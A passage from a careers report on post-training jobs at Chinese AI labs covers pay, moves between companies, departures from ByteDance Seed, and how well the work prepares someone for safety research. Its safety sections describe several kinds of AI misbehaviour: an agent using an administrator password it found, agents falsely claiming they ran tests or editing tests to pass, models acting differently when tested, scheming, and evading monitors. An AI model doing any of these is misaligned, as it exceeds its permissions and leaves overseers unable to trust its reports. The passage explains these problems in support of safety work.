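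Shares widen the gap further, because annual packages include them and monthly salaries normally don't. Maimai also has a commercial interest in a lively job market, because it sells recruitment services. Employers may advertise less than they would pay a strong candidate.

Only two of the pay figures for ordinary staff are specific to post-training. One is from the Shanghai advertisement. The other is from ChinaTechNews, which claims that "core" pre-training, post-training and infrastructure specialists at ByteDance Seed, DeepSeek and Moonshot routinely get at least 10 million yuan a year after three to five years' work. Unless "core" means very few people, that is hard to reconcile with 36Kr's estimate that each large company has 10 to 20 people at that pay level, and either way the figure is a poor basis for career plans.

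For a strong graduate joining a main model team, 1–3 million yuan a year in cash and shares looks like a reasonable guess. A post-training job at a less prominent company, or on a product team, could easily pay less than 1 million.

### Moving between companies

Rival companies pay high salaries for post-training experience because it helps them avoid failed experiments. An engineer who changes companies brings knowledge of which data mixtures have already failed. Yang told Yicai Global that a single experiment can cost from several million to tens of millions of yuan.

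The best-known recent case is Guo Daya, a core contributor to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, whose team introduced GRPO. In April 2026, Chinese media reported that Guo had joined ByteDance Seed for a package of around 100 million yuan. Alibaba had offered to make Guo head of post-training, according to 孙欣. Industry insiders thought Guo chose ByteDance largely because it was concentrating on agents, Guo's specialty.

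Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, moved to Moonshot this year and worked mainly on post-training for coding agents, according to 36Kr. A small group from Seed went to Alibaba to strengthen its reinforcement learning and training infrastructure, ChinaTechNews reports. Yu Bowen left Alibaba with Lin Junyang, and by June Liu Dayiheng was in charge of pre-training, post-training and coding for Qwen, according to 孙欣. A new hire there could have had several changes of management within a few months.

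Changing companies can raise pay quickly. 36Kr describes a front-line researcher born in 1998 whose pay rose from 1 million to 3 million yuan after joining a large company. Some candidates use one offer to negotiate another, and when the two companies are fierce rivals, they can sometimes get a raise without an interview. In interviews, some candidates reveal how their current team trains its models. Candidates can reduce this risk by deciding what is confidential before they interview at a competitor.

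### Departures from Seed and job security

ChinaTechNews reported around December 1, 2026, that nearly 70 technical specialists had left ByteDance's Seed team over the past year, about 30 of them for Tencent. 36Kr gives the same total for 2025, so the departures may be older than ChinaTechNews suggests. Neither outlet gives the team's size, so the number alone doesn't show whether turnover was unusually high.

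Other senior people left ByteDance's Seed team this autumn. Huang Wenhao, its head of model evaluation, left soon after ByteDance moved some evaluation work to its new Alignment & Preparedness department in mid-October, according to 凤凰网's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026). DoNews' *字节Seed研究员蔡天乐离职* reported that the researcher Cai Tianle had also left. Zhou Chang, who led work on images, video and robotics, reportedly left to found a company, though someone close to ByteDance had denied the departure five days earlier, according to 凤凰网's *消息称字节Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向物理AI* (2026).

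People disagree about how serious the departures from ByteDance's Seed team are. An industry insider told 孙欣 in June that mostly product and application staff were leaving, but the autumn departures make that harder to believe. An employee told 36Kr that ByteDance has prepared for losses by keeping two teams of similar ability in some core research areas. This also makes any one engineer easier to replace. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews considers Moonshot and DeepSeek much more stable.

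These departures seem to be mostly voluntary, and there is little sign of companies cutting post-training jobs. Lin expects the shortage of AI staff to last at least three more years. Yang expects it to ease over the next five, with demand staying strong only for the very best people. If both are right, a graduate starting now has a few good years to build a record that will still be valuable when the market is more crowded.

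Some companies pressure new hires to decide quickly. 36Kr describes an offer with a signing bonus of three months' pay for starting within a week, two months' pay within two weeks, and nothing after three weeks. Neither 36Kr nor ChinaTechNews gives typical working hours or non-compete terms. A candidate should ask a future teammate about the hours and get the non-compete terms in writing before resigning from another job, including which employers they cover, how long they last and what the company pays during that time.

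## Whether the work builds skills for AI safety

Post-training work teaches most of the practical skills that AI companies want in safety researchers, but little about the dangers those researchers study. An engineer who has spent two years improving a chatbot could probably run an experiment to make an agent more honest, but may never have measured whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

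### Which skills carry over

Reinforcement learning probably carries over best, because safety teams use it to train agents, though with different rewards. Suppose an agent has to delete old files, lacks permission, and finds an administrator's password in a settings file. A reward of 1 for finishing the task teaches it to use the password. A safety engineer would prefer the agent to stop and ask, and might give that a reward of 0.5. If an automatic check catches one misuse in five and subtracts 1 for each one it catches, using the password still brings an average reward of 0.8, so the agent learns to use it. The penalty has to exceed 2.5 before asking brings the higher average reward. But a larger penalty also gives the agent more to gain from evading the check, so it's usually better to improve the check first. Some training tasks also need to give the agent real authority to act, or it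 may learn to ask permission for everything.

Skill in designing training data carries over to safety work with little adjustment. One duty in OpenAI's advertisement for a safety job, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, is to turn real-world failures into training signals. Post-training engineers do the same with complaints about a chatbot. The main difference in safety work is that some users are attackers who look for gaps in the training examples, so the data has to include requests that no ordinary user would make.

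Reward modeling skills transfer to AI safety, with one large gap. Annotators comparing two chatbot answers can usually see why one is better, but they often can't see deception. If an agent falsely reports that it ran all the tests, an annotator who reads only the report may well prefer it to an honest admission of failure. The engineer has to recognize this problem and show annotators a log of what the agent did.

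Safety evaluation requires different habits from product evaluation, because product teams mostly compare averages while safety teams worry about rare failures. If a model takes no unauthorized actions in 1,000 test tasks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (a common 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests). At a million tasks a day, that would be 3,000 unauthorized actions a day. Product testing also relies on the model behaving the same way outside the test, which isn't safe to assume if the model can recognize when it is being tested.

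Diagnosing reward hacking would probably impress a safety team more than any other skill, and both OpenAI and ByteDance mention the problem in their job ads for safety researchers. An engineer who notices that a coding model passes tests by editing them, traces this to the reward and fixes it has done a small piece of safety research. The next step would be to check whether the model also cheats on unrelated tasks, but a product team has little reason to do that once its own scores are accurate again.

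### What an ordinary post-training job leaves out

Dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Post-training engineers usually check only whether the model refuses to help. A model that refuses reliably can still be able to help if someone gets around the refusal. Measuring this ability takes subject experts and careful handling of the results.

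Most post-training jobs also don't involve interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Engineers can change a model's behavior without knowing which internal processes changed. Some evaluation jobs do involve interpretability. In October 2025, for example, ByteDance advertised for a research scientist in San Jose to design evaluations based on models' internal mechanisms. According to the listing, the company doesn't sponsor H-1B work visas, which would rule out many applicants from China.

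Research on deception is even further from product work. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* describes a team that studies risks well before they can cause harm, partly by building realistic demonstrations of how AI systems could go wrong. A product engineer who finds a model misleading users normally has to stop the behavior quickly, without months to study why it happened.

### What OpenAI asks for

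OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* role is a good example for judging how far post-training experience prepares someone for safety work. The San Francisco team trains models to follow what users intend, check their own work and admit their limitations. One project trains models to add a "confession" after their original answer, honestly reporting any shortcomings. Researchers also develop tests for reward hacking, covert actions and scheming (secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the developers' intentions).

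OpenAI wants hands-on experience training, evaluating or debugging large models, and strong engineering skills in Python and tools such as PyTorch. It also wants experience in reinforcement learning, post-training, preference optimization, evaluation or a related field. An alignment algorithm engineer could meet all of these criteria without having worked on safety. The advertisement doesn't require a degree, published papers or previous safety research.

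The harder requirements concern research, where candidates should be able to turn an unclear question into a measurable experiment and work without close supervision. Someone who has only carried out a manager's training plans would have little evidence of these abilities, even after several years. The job includes publishing results and putting successful methods into OpenAI's models. Pay is $250,000 to $445,000 plus equity.

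This is only one advertisement, and it comes from the part of OpenAI's safety work closest to post-training, so a post-training engineer should meet its requirements fairly easily. It also doesn't show how many successful applicants already had safety papers.

### ByteDance's Alignment & Preparedness team

ByteDance's new safety team is hiring for ten research positions in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), a Reuters story. ByteDance promised the team computing power and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams.

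ByteDance's advertisement puts most emphasis on using reinforcement learning to train agents that stay safe while using tools, running code and carrying out long tasks. The duties are:

- designing environments, rewards and data that reduce deception, reward hacking and unauthorized actions, while keeping agents useful;
- working with experts to assess dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
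- automating red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and training the model to resist the attacks;
- building systems for monitoring and oversight, and measuring how well they work;
- reproducing real failures, finding their causes and getting fixes into products.

ByteDance's minimum requirements are close to OpenAI's. Applicants need a strong grounding in machine learning and statistics, research or engineering experience with language models or reinforcement learning, and the ability to build and debug experiments independently. They also need deep practical experience in at least one area, such as model training, dataset development or evaluation. ByteDance asks for "a genuine commitment to advancing safety alongside capabilities" but sets no minimum degree or number of years.

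ByteDance prefers candidates with experience in agent reinforcement learning, RLHF and high-stakes risks, and with strong papers or open-source code. It also names five research areas: AI control, scalable oversight, chain-of-thought monitoring, mechanistic interpretability and defense against prompt injection. Ordinary post-training work covers few of these. With ten places and a call for "top" researchers, it can probably be much choosier than the minimum requirements suggest.

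The American base salary is $254,400 to $588,000, with possible bonuses and restricted stock. ByteDance hasn't published a range for Beijing or Shanghai.

Some of the team's other planned work resembles post-training. 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026) reports that the team will write rules for model behavior and look for better safety training methods at every stage from pre-training to reinforcement learning. According to DoNews, Yan Lin runs the department and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. The existing Responsible AI team and some members of the Chat team were due to join it. The planned Chat transfers are the best evidence that people can move from chatbot work to safety at ByteDance, although DoNews doesn't describe the Chat staff's earlier work.

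### Other safety jobs at the four companies

ByteDance advertised a Responsible AI research scientist job before the reorganization. It wanted applicants with experience in language model research and familiarity with large-scale training, so a post-training engineer could have been a plausible candidate.

ByteDance's analyst jobs, including the Model Safety Analyst role, require a different background. For the *Model Red-teaming Analyst* job at Doubao (Seed), the company wants a basic understanding of large models, analytical thinking and project management, and prefers candidates who read safety reports or alignment research. An engineer who wants to keep training models should check before applying whether either job includes training work.

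A search found no equivalent safety research jobs at Qwen, Moonshot or Zhipu, though these companies may still have people doing this work. DoNews reports that safety and alignment work at Chinese model developers has mostly been part of company-wide compliance, and that Seed was the first frontier lab in China to give it a separate department. Zhipu was surprised by how quickly GLM-5.3 learned to exploit security flaws, which suggests that someone there measures dangerous capabilities, perhaps under an ordinary algorithm engineer title.

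### What content compliance teaches

Compliance work is easier to describe because China has a national standard for it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued as GB/T 45654-2025, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and supports the filing process for services open to the public that could influence opinion. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory. CSET, the Georgetown University center that published the English translation, thinks it's unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

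The standard lists 31 risks. They include inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, discrimination, copyright infringement, privacy violations and unreliable medical information. Companies test for them with three banks of questions, which they should update at least once a month:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
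| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The 90% threshold is in the main requirements, while the two refusal thresholds appear only in an appendix of reference methods. The third bank has to include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by refusing every political topic.

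An engineer can learn a lot from meeting these thresholds. A model whose true refusal rate on prohibited questions is exactly 95% would fail a 300-question test nearly half the time by chance. To pass reliably, it needs a true rate of about 97%, without refusing too many harmless questions. The engineer also learns to audit labels, because a second person must approve every piece of safety data. Other requirements cover malicious inputs and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behavior, and working on these is useful preparation for security research.

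But none of the 31 risks specifically concerns a model that deceives its developers or acts without permission. In the earlier *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, did tell companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models helping with malware and biological or chemical weapons. That passage was a general warning, separate from the 31 risks that companies had to test for, and the 2025 standard dropped it.

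Some compliance work is also political censorship. Candidates should decide whether they are willing to do it before they accept a job that includes it.

### Is preference tuning safety work?

People in AI safety have argued for years about whether this work builds skills for their field. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, defended his early work on it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He saw training on human judgments as a simple first approach to alignment, and thought researchers needed to get it working before tackling tasks that people can't judge well. Supporters also point out that the work makes models easier to direct and gives people experience with real systems.

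Critics replied that RLHF made AI products more useful and profitable, which sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano thought this effect was small, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway. But he didn't think all RLHF research helped with safety.

The other objection is that preference tuning can hide faults. In an early case that OpenAI described in 2017, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the human judges to be holding it. A chatbot that learns to sound certain when it's wrong has much the same fault and gets better ratings for it.

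Newer evidence strengthens this objection. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader would reward. In everyday use, graders mostly reward what users want, so a product team could easily miss the change. However, the run had no safety training, and the finding concerns reinforcement learning generally, so it doesn't show that every preference-tuned chatbot behaves this way.

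The critics seem right that improving a chatbot's ratings isn't safety work in itself. Christiano also argues that companies would have used RLHF anyway, so one more engineer can claim only limited credit for making models controllable. The skills the job teaches are a better reason to take it, because someone who has trained models is better able to spot one that gets high scores from its grader without serving its users well.

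### Questions to ask the team

The advertisement may not reveal whether a team does product alignment, content compliance or safety alignment. Four questions should help:

- **Which metric decides whether the team had a good quarter?** User ratings and time spent in the app suggest product alignment, and pass rates on the national standard suggest compliance. A safety team should be able to name a failure it is trying to reduce, such as unauthorized actions, and explain how it checks that the model remains useful.
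- **Can the team delay a release, and has it ever done so?** ByteDance's safety researchers provide evidence for deployment decisions, but the advertisement doesn't promise them a veto. Ask for an example and who made the final decision.
- **May the team publish results that make the company's model look bad?** Permission to publish a new training method is less informative. A candidate who hopes to move into safety research later will need some work that outsiders can read.
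- **Who sets the test cases?** If the product manager chooses them all, the team may never look for failures that would delay a launch. ByteDance says it will seek independent testing, so applicants there can ask which outside groups have access to the models and whether they choose their own tests.
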